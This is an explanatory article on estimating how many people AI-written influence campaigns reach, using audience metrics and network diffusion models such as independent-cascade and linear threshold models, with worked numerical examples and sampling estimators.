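# Measuring the audience of AI-written influence campaigns with network diffusion models

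## What counts as the audience of an influence campaign?

An influence campaign is a coordinated and usually covert effort to shift public opinion or debate. Governments, political operators and firms that sell the service run such campaigns. Some of them now use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write the material. The number of people who saw a campaign is the obvious thing to measure, but it is hard to get.

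Social media platforms hold data on what they show their users, but researchers, journalists and election officials rarely get to see it. They work from public data on which accounts posted or reshared a message, how many likes it collected, and sometimes who follows whom. Network diffusion models are one way to get an audience figure from this public data. They treat a message as travelling from account to account along follow links, with a certain chance of moving on at each step, and estimate how many people it reaches.

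### How campaigns use language models

Influence campaigns use AI mostly for routine writing. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, covers nine influence operations. In several of them, the operators used the model to draft or rework articles in newsrooms that already had human editors. Others had it invent biographies for reporters who did not exist. An account with an invented name, face and life story is called a persona. One commercial platform in the report managed about a thousand fake accounts.

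An "AI-written" campaign is often only partly written by AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) traces an operation whose members used ChatGPT for posts on five platforms and for replies to real users of Substack, a newsletter site. The replies typically asked users to follow the operation's channel. But when OpenAI checked 36 articles on the website behind the posts, it found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that operators typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and seldom stay on one platform.

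The companies that make the models can catch this material early, sometimes before anyone has posted it, but they can't directly see what happens to it afterwards. Once an operation goes live, Anthropic relies on open-source research, industry data and public reporting.

### The chain from writing to belief

A text must go through several steps before it changes anyone's mind, and a campaign can fail at any of them. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, list four things a propagandist needs: a model, access to it, a means of disseminating the output, and an effect on the target. Anyone counting an audience needs to split dissemination into smaller steps, which gives this sequence: the text is written, posted, delivered to a feed, seen, engaged with, passed on, and believed.

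A feed is the stream of posts that a platform assembles for each user. Delivery and seeing are separate steps, because a user may close the app before scrolling down to a post that the platform has delivered to their feed. A reshare starts these steps again with a new set of followers.

The usual audience measures come from different links of this chain, and potential exposure comes from the posting link. A person is potentially exposed if they follow at least one account that shared the message, whether or not they saw it. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, measured it by listing the accounts that 1,496 survey respondents followed and retrieving everything those accounts had posted over eight months. They could not tell which posts the respondents had seen. Like many researchers, they shorten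 the term to "exposure", which makes their figures easy to misread.

Exposure in the strict sense corresponds to the link "seen", meaning that the message appeared on a person's screen at least once. Measuring it from outside a platform takes some effort. For *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022), Robertson, Green and colleagues had volunteers install a browser extension that saved a copy of each page of search results they saw. Advertisers pay for exposure, so they often set a minimum for what counts. One criterion in *Anatomy of Reach in Video Advertising* (2025), a guide from the advertising trade body IAB, is that half of the ad's pixels are in view for at least a second.

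This same link gives two counts, reach and impressions. Reach is the number of distinct people exposed. Impressions, which platforms often label "views", are the number of times the post appeared on a screen, including repeats. Google's *Unique Reach* gives the example of someone who sees an ad on a phone, a desktop computer and a tablet, which counts as three impressions and a reach of one. Dividing impressions by reach gives the average frequency, or how many times each person saw the post on average. Reach is harder to count across platforms because the same person may see the message on both X and Telegram, and according to IAB, there is no widely adopted method for removing such duplicates.

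Engagement covers the next two links. It means the recorded actions on a post, such as likes, replies, clicks and shares. People do not click at random, so engagement is not a representative sample of exposure. Robertson and colleagues scored news sites from −1 (only Democrats share them) to 1 (only Republicans do) and compared strong partisans of both sides. In 2018 the gap between the two groups was 0.062 in the search results they saw and 0.106 in the results they clicked. An analyst who inferred the audience from the clicks would have overstated its partisan divide by about 70%. The distortion could well be a different size on a social feed, because search engine users ask for what they get.

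None of these measures captures whether a campaign changed what people believe or do. Erhardt and Pentland (2021), in *Disambiguating Disinformation*, caution that exposure online does not necessarily correspond to changed behaviour offline. Belief may also be the wrong outcome to look for. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, write that Russian operations now rarely try to change what people believe and instead try to influence what they talk about. The researchers they interviewed had tracked fabricated stories from social media into Google searches.

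### One post, five audience figures

In an invented example, a campaign wants residents to distrust their town's new waterworks. It uses a language model to draft a post and publishes it from an account that poses as a local plumber and has 2,000 followers. Three real people reshare the post: a blogger with 5,000 followers, the organiser of a parents' group with 1,500, and a retired engineer with 500.

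Adding up the four accounts' follower counts gives 9,000, but some people follow more than one account and are counted each time. If 4,500 people follow exactly one account, 1,600 follow two, 300 follow three and 100 follow all four, the accounts have 6,500 distinct followers.

Of the 6,500, only 1,300 see the post. The rest do not open the app that day, or the feed ranks the post too low for them to see it. The platform also recommends it to 200 people who follow none of the four accounts, which brings the total to 1,500 people. Some see it more than once as the reshares come in, so it is displayed 2,400 times, or 1.6 times per person. The post collects 45 likes, 8 replies, 4 clicks on its link and the 3 reshares, for a total of 60 recorded actions.

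| Figure | What it counts | Link of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | Follower counts of the four sharers, added up | Posted |
| 6,500 | Potential exposure: distinct people who follow at least one sharer | Posted |
| 2,400 | Impressions | Seen |
| 1,500 | Reach | Seen |
| 60 | Engagement | Engaged with, passed on |

A news story could present any of these five numbers as the post's audience, and the largest is 150 times the smallest. Only one of them, 1,500, is the number of people who saw the post. It is unknown how many of those people now distrust the waterworks.

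Researchers do use the top row, usually for want of anything better. *Mapping the interaction between science and misinformation in COVID-19 tweets* (2025) is a study of tweets collected at or soon after posting, too early for likes or retweets to have built up. It therefore defines the exposure E of a set of tweets S as

E(S) = Σ K(m), summed over every tweet m in S,

where K(m) is the number of followers the author had when posting tweet m. The sum counts a follower once per tweet, so two tweets from an account with 1,000 followers score 2,000. The researchers behind *Stop the [Image] Steal* (2022), a study of images in the campaign to discredit the 2020 US election, had follower counts but no lists of who the followers were. They could not work out the overlap, and they warn that this greatly inflates their exposure estimates.

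In the advertising industry, IAB's *Social Media Definitions* (2015) restricts the use of "potential reach", a projection from friends, followers or fans, to planning a campaign. For evaluating a campaign afterwards, it allows estimates of actual reach if whoever makes them discloses and supports the method.

Audience figures for real campaigns vary in the same way. For the Russian operation on Twitter around the 2016 US election, Twitter reported 288 million views over two and a half months and 1.4 million direct interactions. Eady and colleagues found that 63% of their sample had been potentially exposed over eight months. They applied that share to roughly 51 million American Twitter users and estimated that 32 million people were potentially exposed. They regard the view count as an extreme upper bound on the number of potentially exposed users, and the interaction count as an extreme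 lower bound. The three figures count views, interactions and potentially exposed users, and none of them measures the campaign's reach.

### Where the sharers sit

Getting from 9,000 to 6,500 in the example also required knowing who follows whom. This information makes up the social graph, the network of accounts (nodes) and follow or friend links (edges) along which posts can pass. On a platform such as X, the links have a direction, because an account can sign up to receive another account's posts without being followed back.

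The reshares of one original post form a cascade. If the blogger and the engineer both got the post from the plumber, and the organiser got it from the blogger, the cascade is a tree with the plumber at the root and two branches, one of them two steps long. A fifth person who follows none of these four might reshare the post after the platform recommends it. That reshare has no parent in the graph, so it starts a second tree, and the cascade becomes a forest, or set of trees.

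The sharers' positions in the graph can affect potential exposure as much as their number does. With the same four accounts and follower counts, potential exposure is 5,000 if everyone who follows the plumber, the organiser or the engineer also follows the blogger, and 9,000 if nobody follows more than one of the four. Like and share counts could be the same in both cases.

People who reshare also matter more than the campaign's own accounts, at least in the one large case with good data. Most of the potential exposure that Eady and colleagues recorded came from retweets by ordinary accounts that the respondents followed, and this share had reached 75–80% by election day. Counting only the Russian accounts' followers would have missed most of this exposure.

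An estimate of reach can be called a network-position reach measure if it depends on where the sharers sit in the social graph as well as on how many there are. Independent-cascade and threshold models, which simulate a message spreading along the graph's links, are the best-known way to compute one. Platforms have less need of such estimates because, as Erhardt and Pentland point out, they can work out after the fact how many users they showed a campaign's content to. Outsiders don't have these exposure records, so the question is whether the sharers' positions in the graph can stand in for them.

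In the waterworks example, a perfect map of the graph yields 6,500 people, but the analyst still has to know that only a fifth of them saw the post. Even then, the estimate is 1,300 and misses the 200 people who saw it through recommendations. The fraction who saw a post usually has to be inferred from other data. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, modelled Italian political Twitter with one stage for what users see and another for what they retweet. They had no record of views, so they assumed that the number of posts a user sees rises linearly with that user's past retweeting, and fitted the slope and the baseline. They then judged the model by how well it reproduced retweets. In every month but one, it did better than assuming that each month repeats the last. This is decent evidence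 that the model predicts retweeting, but the data could not show whether its estimates of views were right.

The graph has also become harder to obtain. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025), a field experiment on X, required data on who had started following two health accounts. According to the paper, getting this data would have been trivial with Twitter's old data interface but was impossible with the new one. The researchers instead asked the account holders for their follower lists, and one of the two, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, declined.

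### What changes when a model does the writing

All of this was true of campaigns that people typed by hand. Language models make the counting harder in two ways.

AI can multiply a campaign's output without increasing its audience in proportion. Goldstein and colleagues expected lower writing costs to let more actors run campaigns and to let each campaign grow. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, likewise holds that generative AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, while leaving open whether they influence opinion. One network that Anthropic shut down had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of the articles drew little observable engagement. Low engagement doesn't prove that the audience was small, since people read far more than they click, but it is not evidence of a large one. Measures that add up followers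 for every message can greatly overstate the audience when output rises. If the fake plumber goes from 4 posts a day to 400, the formula from the COVID-19 study raises the day's exposure from 8,000 to 800,000, even though the account still has the same 2,000 followers.

The other difficulty is recognising the message. Investigators have often found campaigns through identical text pasted across many accounts, and Goldstein and colleagues predicted that language models would remove this clue by wording every copy differently. The sites in the network Anthropic reported did something similar. They published near-identical articles on one conflict within three minutes of each other, changing the tone for each region.

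Rewording splits one message into many cascades, which makes its audience harder to count. Suppose forty accounts each post their own version of the waterworks claim, and each version reaches 300 people. The claim has then reached between 300 people, if every version reached the same readers, and 12,000, if no reader saw more than one. Follower lists for the forty accounts would help narrow that range, but an analyst who has recognised only 25 of the versions will have only 25 lists and may not know that any are missing.

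## How do cascade and threshold models compute reach?

A map of who follows whom shows the routes a post could take. To estimate the audience from this map, an analyst also needs a rule for how often a post moves from one account to the next. Most researchers use either the independent-cascade model or the linear threshold model. Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos set out both in what is now the standard form in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (2003), which they expanded into a journal article in 2015. They wanted to find which few people a company should give free samples to so that as many others as possible take up its product. An analyst measuring a campaign can use the same models with the starting accounts already known.

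Both models start with a set S of active accounts, called seeds. Every other account is inactive. The process runs in steps and stops when a step activates no new accounts. Once active, an account stays active. The models differ in what it takes to activate an account.

### The independent-cascade model

In the independent-cascade model, when an account u becomes active, it gets one chance to activate each follower v, and succeeds with a probability p(u,v) specific to that link. The attempts are independent, so someone who follows several active accounts gets several separate chances of becoming active.

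A graph with four accounts is small enough to work out by hand. Account a posts a message. Accounts b and c follow a, while d follows b and c but not a. Each link transmits the message with probability 0.5, so b and c each become active with probability 0.5. The message can reach d through b, which takes two successful transmissions and has probability 0.25, or through c, with the same probability. Because the two routes share no links, the probability that both fail is 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, so d becomes active with probability 0.4375.

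The sum of these chances is the expected spread, written σ(S). It is the average number of active accounts at the end of a process that starts from S:

σ({a}) = 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4375 = 2.4375.

The 1 at the front counts node *a*, the seed. Because σ includes the seeds, an analyst who applies it to a campaign seeded by a thousand fake accounts has to subtract a thousand to get the audience.

### The linear threshold model

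Threshold models come from sociology. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), Mark Granovetter defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must do something before that person does it too. He suggested applying the idea to riots, strikes, voting and rumours. Small differences in thresholds can greatly change how many people act. If five people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the first acts unprompted and the rest join one by one. If the second person's threshold is 2 instead of 1, only the first person acts.

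The linear threshold model gives every link a weight, and the weights of the links into any one account add up to at most 1. Each account also has a threshold, drawn at random between 0 and 1 with every value equally likely. An account becomes active once the total weight of the links from active accounts it follows reaches its threshold. Kempe and colleagues draw the thresholds at random because nobody knows the real ones, so σ is an average over all possible thresholds.

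On the four-account graph, with every weight set to 0.5, b and c again each have a 0.5 chance of becoming active. Both become active with probability 0.25, in which case the weights into d add up to 1 and d is certain to become active. Exactly one becomes active with probability 0.5, and d then has a 0.5 chance. The total chance for d is therefore 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and σ({a}) = 2.5.

The results, 2.4375 and 2.5, differ only because of the case where b and c are both active. In the cascade model, b and c each have a separate 0.5 chance of activating d, so d activates with probability 0.75. In the threshold model, their two weights of 0.5 sum to 1, so d is certain to activate.

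### Tossing the coins in advance

Kempe and colleagues proved that computing reach in either model is equivalent to finding which accounts are connected to the seeds in a random network. In the cascade model, it makes no difference whether the coin for a link is tossed when the message arrives or beforehand. One can therefore toss all the coins at the start, keep the links that succeed, called live edges, and delete the others. An account ends up active exactly when a path of live edges leads to it from a seed.

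The four-account graph has four coins and so 16 equally likely results, which fall into four groups:

| Live edges out of a | Number of results | Active accounts, added up over those results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Only to b | 4 | 10 |
| Only to c | 4 | 10 |
| To both b and c | 4 | 15 |

The total is 39 active accounts over 16 results, and 39/16 is 2.4375, as before. For any graph, the formula is

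σ(S) = Σ Prob(X) · R(S, X), summed over every possible set X of live edges,

where R(S, X) is the number of accounts, seeds included, that a path in X connects to S.

The threshold model chooses live edges differently. Each account keeps at most one of its incoming links. Its probability of keeping a given link equals that link's weight, and the remaining probability is that it keeps none. This works because the total weight of the links from active accounts equals both the chance that a random threshold is no higher than that total and the chance that the kept link comes from an active account. In the example, b and c each keep their link half the time, and d always keeps one of its two. The 8 equally likely results contain 20 active accounts in all, an average of 2.5.

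Listing the results also shows how much a single run can differ from the average. In the cascade model, the message never leaves a in 4 of the 16 results, reaches one other account in 4, two in 5, and all three in 3. A real campaign happens only once, so its reach can differ from σ, the average over possible outcomes, even when σ is computed exactly.

Live edges also explain why separately modelled audiences can't simply be added up. In the cascade model, the expected spread is 1.5 from b alone and 1.5 from c alone, but starting from both gives 2.75 rather than 3, because d can become active only once. Kempe and colleagues proved that such diminishing returns hold on every graph in both models. Adding up separately computed values of σ for forty coordinated accounts can therefore overstate their combined expected spread, but never understate it.

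### Does "active" mean shared or seen?

Papers differ on what makes an account "active". For Kempe and colleagues, an active person has adopted an innovation, and *Stability of Influence Maximization* (2015) similarly describes active nodes as having adopted a behaviour. In *How to Network in Online Social Networks* (2014), active nodes have the information. Many papers on algorithms leave the term undefined, which is harmless there because the mathematics is the same either way. An audience metric needs a definition because the people who share a post and the people who see it are very different groups.

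Suppose "active" means "shared". On the four-account graph, the independent-cascade model expects 1.4375 people besides a to share the message. Both b and c follow a, so they are exposed to the message whether or not they share it. Account d is exposed if at least one of b and c shares it, which has a probability of 0.75. The expected number of people exposed besides a is therefore 2.75, almost twice the expected number of sharers. This assumes that followers see everything shared by the accounts they follow. If they don't, 2.75 is the expected potential exposure, and the reach is lower.

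If "active" means "saw", the audience besides a is 1.4375, and each link's probability has to cover both one person sharing the post and the next person seeing it. A single decision to reshare puts a post in front of all of a person's followers, but the model treats each follower's exposure as independent. For example, suppose an account with 1,000 followers reshares one post in 50, and half the followers see what it reshares. The probability per link is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, so the model predicts about ten viewers for nearly every post. In reality, one post in 50 would get about 500 viewers and the other 49 would get none, which gives the same average of ten.

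Some researchers have built the distinction into the model. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Information Coverage Maximization in Social Networks*, call people "informed" if they follow an active account but have not become active themselves. They define information coverage as

F(S) = expected active accounts + expected informed accounts.

For the four accounts this is 2.4375 + 1.3125 = 3.75, which is account a plus the 2.75 people exposed. The informed accounts can also count for less if their number is multiplied by a weight λ between 0 and 1. To measure reach, an analyst has to set λ to 1, because a person who saw the post and did nothing still belongs to the audience.

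In *From Content Sharing to Opinion Shaping*, Biondi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) model each person as unaware, aware or a spreader. Everyone who follows a spreader becomes aware. An aware person then reshares with a certain probability, making one decision that applies to all their followers. They built the model to study how opinions change. It has no recommendation feed, so a post can reach only the followers of people who spread it.

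With a resharing probability of 0.5, the three models compare as follows on the four-account graph:

| Model | Expected sharers besides a | Expected people exposed besides a |
|---|---|---|
| Independent cascade | 1.4375 | 2.75 |
| Linear threshold | 1.5 | 2.75 |
| Biondi and colleagues | 1.375 | 2.75 |

The models give different figures for sharers because they treat d differently. When b and c both share, d gets two chances to share under the independent cascade, is certain to share under linear thresholds, and makes one decision in the model by Biondi and colleagues. The exposure figures match only because nobody follows d. If d had 10,000 followers, the models would also give different audience sizes.

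None of the three limits attention, so a person can become active for any number of messages, however many compete to be seen. In the model of Italian political Twitter by Pisani and colleagues, each user sees a limited number of posts in a period. The model divides these views among the accounts it covers in proportion to each account's number of posts raised to a power γ, which is fitted to data. If γ = 1 and a user sees 50 posts, an account that wrote 4 of the 100 posts available gets 2 of those views on average. If it writes 400 posts and the others still write 96, it gets about 40. Posting 100 times as much brings only about 20 times the views, and the account can never get more than 50. For campaigns that use language models to post in bulk, this seems a more sensible starting point than assuming each post's chance of spreading is unaffected by the number of other posts.

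### One source or several?

The usual argument for choosing one model over the other is based on how many people it takes to get someone to act. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, call something a simple contagion if contact with one source is enough. Colds are an example, and so are football scores, which people can repeat after hearing them once. A complex contagion requires contact with two or more sources.

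Ten posts from one account can spread a claim in a simple contagion but not in a complex one, which requires exposure to more than one source. If each exposure in a simple contagion has a probability P of passing the claim on, the chance that it has been passed on after E exposures is 1 − (1 − P)^E. With P = 0.1, ten exposures raise this chance to 65%, even if they all come from the same person. The independent-cascade model gives each link a single chance, so an analyst would represent an account that repeats a claim ten times by raising the probability on its links from 0.1 to 0.65.

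Seeing a post is a simple contagion, because following one account that shares it is enough. Sharing it could be a simple or complex contagion. Centola and Macy give four reasons why people may wait for several sources before acting: the action may be worthwhile only if others join in, a claim may be hard to believe until several people repeat it, a behaviour may look illegitimate until friends take it up, and emotions may build up in a crowd. Credibility and legitimacy seem most relevant to resharing political content. Their examples include rumours that people pass on at first hearing, which are simple contagions, and bizarre urban legends, which may need confirmation. A fabricated news story could resemble either, and finding out which requires data on real cascades.

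The effect of overlapping audiences on an estimate depends on whether people need to see a post from one source or two before resharing it. In the waterworks example, the four sharers had 6,500 distinct followers, of whom 2,000 followed at least two of them. If resharing is a simple contagion, where one source is enough, any of the 6,500 might pass the post on. If it takes two sources, only the 2,000 can, at least in the next step. Adding up separate audiences can also underestimate the spread as well as overestimate it. Suppose d shares only if both b and c do. The spread is 1 starting from b or c alone, but 3 starting from both, which is more than the 2 we would get by adding the separate spreads.

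Researchers often use the linear threshold model when they suspect a complex contagion, but the standard version is a poor match. Because its thresholds are random, some are very low, and a single source with a weight of 0.5 still activates half of its followers on average. To require two sources, a modeller has to fix the thresholds above the weight of any single link. A small change in the thresholds can then greatly change the result. On the four-account graph, a message from a activates all four accounts if every threshold is 0.5, but reaches only a if every threshold is 0.51. Kempe and colleagues point out that the number of active accounts no longer has diminishing returns once the thresholds are fixed, so their guarantees do not carry over.

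Cascade and threshold models also make different predictions about who gets the message. Sociologists have long held that "long ties", links between people who have few contacts in common, carry news quickly from one community to another. Centola and Macy tested this on a simulated ring of people linked to their neighbours, replacing some local links with random distant ones. With higher thresholds, it took more random links to speed up the spread and fewer to stop it altogether. A single distant link isn't enough to spread something that people need to get from two sources. But this result depends on strict thresholds. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) reaches the opposite conclusion by allowing for noise, meaning that people occasionally act even though too few others have. An estimate of whether a campaign spread beyond its home community could therefore depend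 on how strictly the modeller believes people keep to their thresholds.

### Estimating σ on a real network

Listing every set of live edges works for four links but not for many more, since a graph with 100 links has about 1.3 × 10^30 possible sets. Faster methods exist for special cases such as trees, but the general problem is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as a large family of counting problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. Požar and Krész (2026) explain why in *Fast and Scalable Influence Estimation in the Independent Cascade Model*. When every link has a probability of 0.5, an account's chance of becoming active is the fraction of all possible sets of links that connect it to the seed. For d this is 7 out of 16, or 0.4375. Computing the chance exactly therefore means counting the connecting sets, which is known to be #P-hard. Wang and colleagues proved that computing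 exact information coverage, which includes viewers as well as sharers, is also #P-hard in both models.

The standard way around this is Monte Carlo simulation, in which a program runs the process many times with fresh random numbers and averages the results. Kempe and colleagues used 10,000 runs for each set of seeds and found the quality of the estimates comparable to that from 300,000 or more. The standard error of a single account's estimated chance of becoming active is at most 1/(2√M) after M runs, or 0.005 for 10,000 runs. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

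The error in the total depends on how much the cascades vary in size. On the four-account graph, the cascade model's result has a standard deviation of about 1.06. With 100 runs, the standard error of σ is about 0.11, which is too large to tell 2.4375 from 2.5. With 10,000 runs, it is 0.011, which is small enough.

On larger networks, using too few runs can give a much worse estimate. If a post activates 100 people in 999 runs out of 1,000 and a million people in the remaining one, its σ is about 1,100. But an analyst who runs the simulation 100 times has a 90% chance of missing the large cascade and reporting 100. All of those runs would give the same result, so the analyst would see no sign of the error.

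Borgs, Brautbar and colleagues introduced reverse-reachable sampling in *Maximizing Social Influence in Nearly Optimal Time* (2012). The program picks one account at random from the network and traces links back from it, tossing the coin for each link, to find the set of all accounts that could have activated that account. For the linear threshold model, the search follows at most one link back from each account. The program repeats this many times and estimates σ by multiplying the share of sets that contain at least one seed by the number of accounts in the network.

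On the four-account graph, the set for a always contains a, the sets for b and c each contain it with probability 0.5, and the set for d contains it with probability 0.4375. These probabilities average 0.609375, and multiplying by the 4 accounts gives 2.4375 again. The method resembles an opinion poll in which the pollster picks people at random and checks whether the message would have reached them.

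Like a poll, it is also imprecise for rare groups. In a network of a million accounts, a σ of 1,000 means that one set in a thousand contains a seed. A sample of 100,000 sets contains about 100 of these, which gives a standard error of about 10%. The chance that the estimate is off by half or more is under one in 10,000, according to a standard bound used in *Budget-Independent Influence Maximization in Nearly Linear Time* (Zhang, 2026). If σ is only 10, the same 100,000 sets contain about one hit, which is too few for a useful estimate. *Efficient Algorithms for Influence Maximization in General Models and Observed Cascades* (Spaeh, Haris and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case in which the accounts are linked only in pairs, and the number of samples needed to estimate one account's spread grows in proportion to the size of the network.

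Reverse sampling is useful for comparing many possible seed sets, because the same samples can be reused for all of them. An analyst measuring a campaign has only one seed set. If the campaign's cascades are small, forward simulation takes little compute, since each run processes only the few accounts that become active and their followers.

### What the 2026 algorithms add

Much of the recent progress is in speed. The method from Borgs and colleagues takes longer the more seeds one wants to choose. The conference version of their paper claimed otherwise, and they later corrected it, according to Seddighin's *Maximizing Social Influence in Almost Linear Time* (2026). Seddighin removed the dependence on the number of seeds, so the running time now grows roughly in proportion to the size of the network. Zhang independently obtained the same result by working with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and credits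 Seddighin with being first. These advances help with choosing seeds, so they do little for someone who already knows which accounts started a campaign. Halving the permitted error also multiplies the bound on the running time of Zhang's method by eight, compared with four for the older approach.

Spaeh and colleagues developed a faster algorithm for general threshold models, in which the influence of active neighbours can combine in ways other than addition. On a Facebook graph of 4,039 accounts, their algorithm used a tenth of the samples that its predecessor needed for large sets of seeds, and ran 200 times faster. For independent cascades, they proved that the number of samples needed can depend on how many steps the message travels instead of on how many accounts the network has. This greatly reduces the number of samples needed for messages that die out after a few reshares.

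Požar and Krész's work is the most directly useful for measurement. They compared formulas that estimate each account's chance of becoming active from its neighbours' chances, without simulation. This is difficult because neighbours do not become active independently. Suppose a is no longer a seed and has only a 0.5 chance of becoming active. Then b and c each have a 0.25 chance, and treating them as independent gives d a chance of 0.234. The true figure is 0.219, because b and c can become active only if a does, so they tend to become active together. Such errors can build up in large networks with many loops.

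Their best formula tracks some of these loops. On seven real networks, its typical error in an account's probability was 0.0073. It took a median of 0.57 seconds on a prepared graph, compared with 78 seconds for Monte Carlo simulation. A simpler formula had an error of 0.0092 and took 0.04 seconds. The errors grew as the messages spread more widely, reaching 0.018 for the best formula in the hardest setting. Because these methods give a probability for every account, an election official could add up the probabilities for one town's accounts to get the expected audience there.

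All these accuracy figures measure how closely the faster algorithms reproduce the model's results, not whether messages really spread that way. Požar and Krész checked their formulas against simulations of the independent cascade. Spaeh and colleagues report results on "observed cascades" from Twitter, but these are random subsets of the links in a Twitter graph, not records of real posts.

Cascade models also take the link probabilities as given, and these can matter far more than the choice of algorithm. Kempe and colleagues tried two values on a network of 10,748 physicists linked by joint papers. With a probability of 1% per link, each seed activated about three other people on average. With 10%, a single well-chosen seed activated almost a quarter of the network. Both values were assumptions, and estimating realistic ones takes data on real cascades. An analyst who already knows who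 shared a message can avoid part of the problem by not having to predict the sharing.

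## How can reach be estimated after a campaign has run?

After a campaign has run, an analyst often has a list of the accounts that shared a message, so they no longer have to forecast the sharing. They still have to estimate how many people follow those accounts and how many of those followers saw the message.

### Five sharers, two audiences

Suppose five accounts share message A, five share message B, and each account has 100 followers. The accounts that share A have 80 followers in common, and each has another 20 who follow none of the other four. Nobody follows more than one of the accounts that share B. Potential exposure is therefore 80 + 5 × 20 = 180 people for A and 5 × 100 = 500 for B.

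If each follower has a 0.2 chance of seeing any one share, independently of the others, someone who follows all five sharers of A misses every share with probability 0.8^5, or about 0.33. That leaves a 0.67 chance of seeing the message at least once. In general,

expected reach = Σ [1 − (1 − q)^k(v)], summed over every follower v,

where q is the chance of seeing one share and k(v) is the number of sharers that v follows. For A this gives 80 × 0.672 + 100 × 0.2, or about 74 people.

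| | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|
| Sharers | 5 | 5 |
| Follower counts, added up | 500 | 500 |
| Potential exposure | 180 | 500 |
| Expected impressions | 100 | 100 |
| Expected reach | 74 | 100 |

Only the follower lists show that B reached more people.

The size of the difference depends on q. If followers see only one share in 50, expected reach is 9.7 for A and 10 for B, so the overlap hardly matters. If they see every share, expected reach is 180 for A and 500 for B. Mapping the overlap is most worthwhile where people see a large fraction of the posts shared by the accounts they follow.

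The formula also assumes that a person who has seen one share is no more likely than anyone else to see the next. Suppose instead that a fifth of the followers are online and see every share, while the rest see none. Both messages still get 100 impressions, and the reach of B is still 100, but the reach of A falls to 36. Real behaviour is probably somewhere in between, since some people check their feeds far more often than others.

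The estimate also has to exclude followers who belong to the campaign. Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026), in *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, studied 734,173 accounts on X that repeatedly posted the same Chinese-language texts. In cascades with at least 1,000 reactions, most of the reactions to these accounts' posts came from other coordinated accounts. If such accounts also follow one another, follower lists can greatly overstate the human audience. If 300 of the 500 followers in B were campaign accounts, the potential exposure would be 200 real people and the expected reach would be 40.

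### Actual and expected reach

Knowing the sharers also removes much of the uncertainty that comes from chance. *On Influence Tail Bounds in Online Social Networks* (Simpson, Lakshmanan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how far a campaign's actual reach can be from its expected reach. One account has two followers, each of which becomes active with probability 0.5. Each of the two has its own set of followers, who are certain to become active if it does. If each set has 1,000 followers, the expected reach is 1,002, counting the first account. But there is a 25% chance that the message reaches nobody beyond that account, and a 25% chance that it reaches all 2,003.

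They therefore ask for the largest reach that a set of seeds attains with a given probability, such as 90%. Their simplest method runs the independent-cascade model many times and reads the answer off the distribution of results. To get every probability in that distribution right to within ε, except with a failure chance of δ, it takes

s = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

runs. For their largest network, 37,000 GitHub developers, their settings work out at about 2,200 runs.

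On all four real networks in the study, expected reach was higher than guaranteed reach, often by a lot. This is partly because a figure that a campaign exceeds nine times in ten is normally below the average. But the average was also too optimistic when the study set the probability to 50%, which gives the median, because a few very large cascades pull the average up. The "actual" reach in these tests comes from simulations on real networks, so the study doesn't show how well the model matches real audiences.

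In their example, an analyst who knows which accounts became active also knows whether the message reached 1, 1,002 or 2,003 people. In the five-sharer case, it is still random whether each follower saw the message. If followers act independently, the standard deviation of reach is about 6 people for A and 9 for B. With 100 times as many followers of each kind, the standard deviation is less than 1% of reach for either message, and error in q matters much more. At the original follower counts, raising q from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles B's expected reach to 200 and increases A's to 114.

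### Sampling the network

Researchers often can't get complete follower lists, so *Estimating Exposure to Information on Social Networks* (Nettasinghe, Naaman and colleagues, 2022) estimates the audience from a sample of accounts. It estimates the "exposed fraction" f̄, which is the share of people in the network who were potentially exposed.

The basic method picks accounts at random and reports the fraction that were potentially exposed, meaning that at least one of their contacts shared the message. Like reverse-reachable sampling, it is imprecise for rare groups. If 1% of a network is potentially exposed, a sample of 1,000 accounts gives a standard error of 0.31 percentage points.

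The other method uses the friendship paradox, which is that people's friends have, on average, more friends than they do. This happens because well-connected people appear on many friend lists. The program picks a random link and takes one of its two ends, so an account's chance of selection is proportional to its number of links, d. To correct for this, it weights each exposed account by k̄/d, where k̄ is the average number of links in the network:

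estimate = (k̄/n) · Σ f(Y)/d(Y), summed over the n sampled accounts Y,

where f(Y) is 1 if Y is exposed and 0 if not.

Both estimators are right on average, so the better one is the one with the lower variance. The variance is f̄(1 − f̄)/n for uniform sampling and (k̄·E[f/d] − f̄²)/n for the friendship-paradox method, where E[f/d] is the average of f/d over the whole network. The friendship-paradox method is therefore better if k̄/d averages less than 1 among the exposed people, which requires most of them to be well connected. In the example with 1% exposed, suppose the average account has 100 links. If everyone exposed has 400 links, the standard error is 0.15 percentage points with the friendship-paradox method, compared with 0.31 for uniform sampling. If they have 50 each, it is 0.45 with the friendship-paradox method.

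An analyst rarely knows in advance how well connected the exposed people are, so Nettasinghe and colleagues offer a rule of thumb. The friendship-paradox method does better when popular accounts share the message and tend to link to one another, or when unpopular accounts share it and popular accounts tend to link to unpopular ones. Uniform sampling does better in the other two combinations. It also has lower variance when sharing is unrelated to popularity, at least for the two common types of network they checked.

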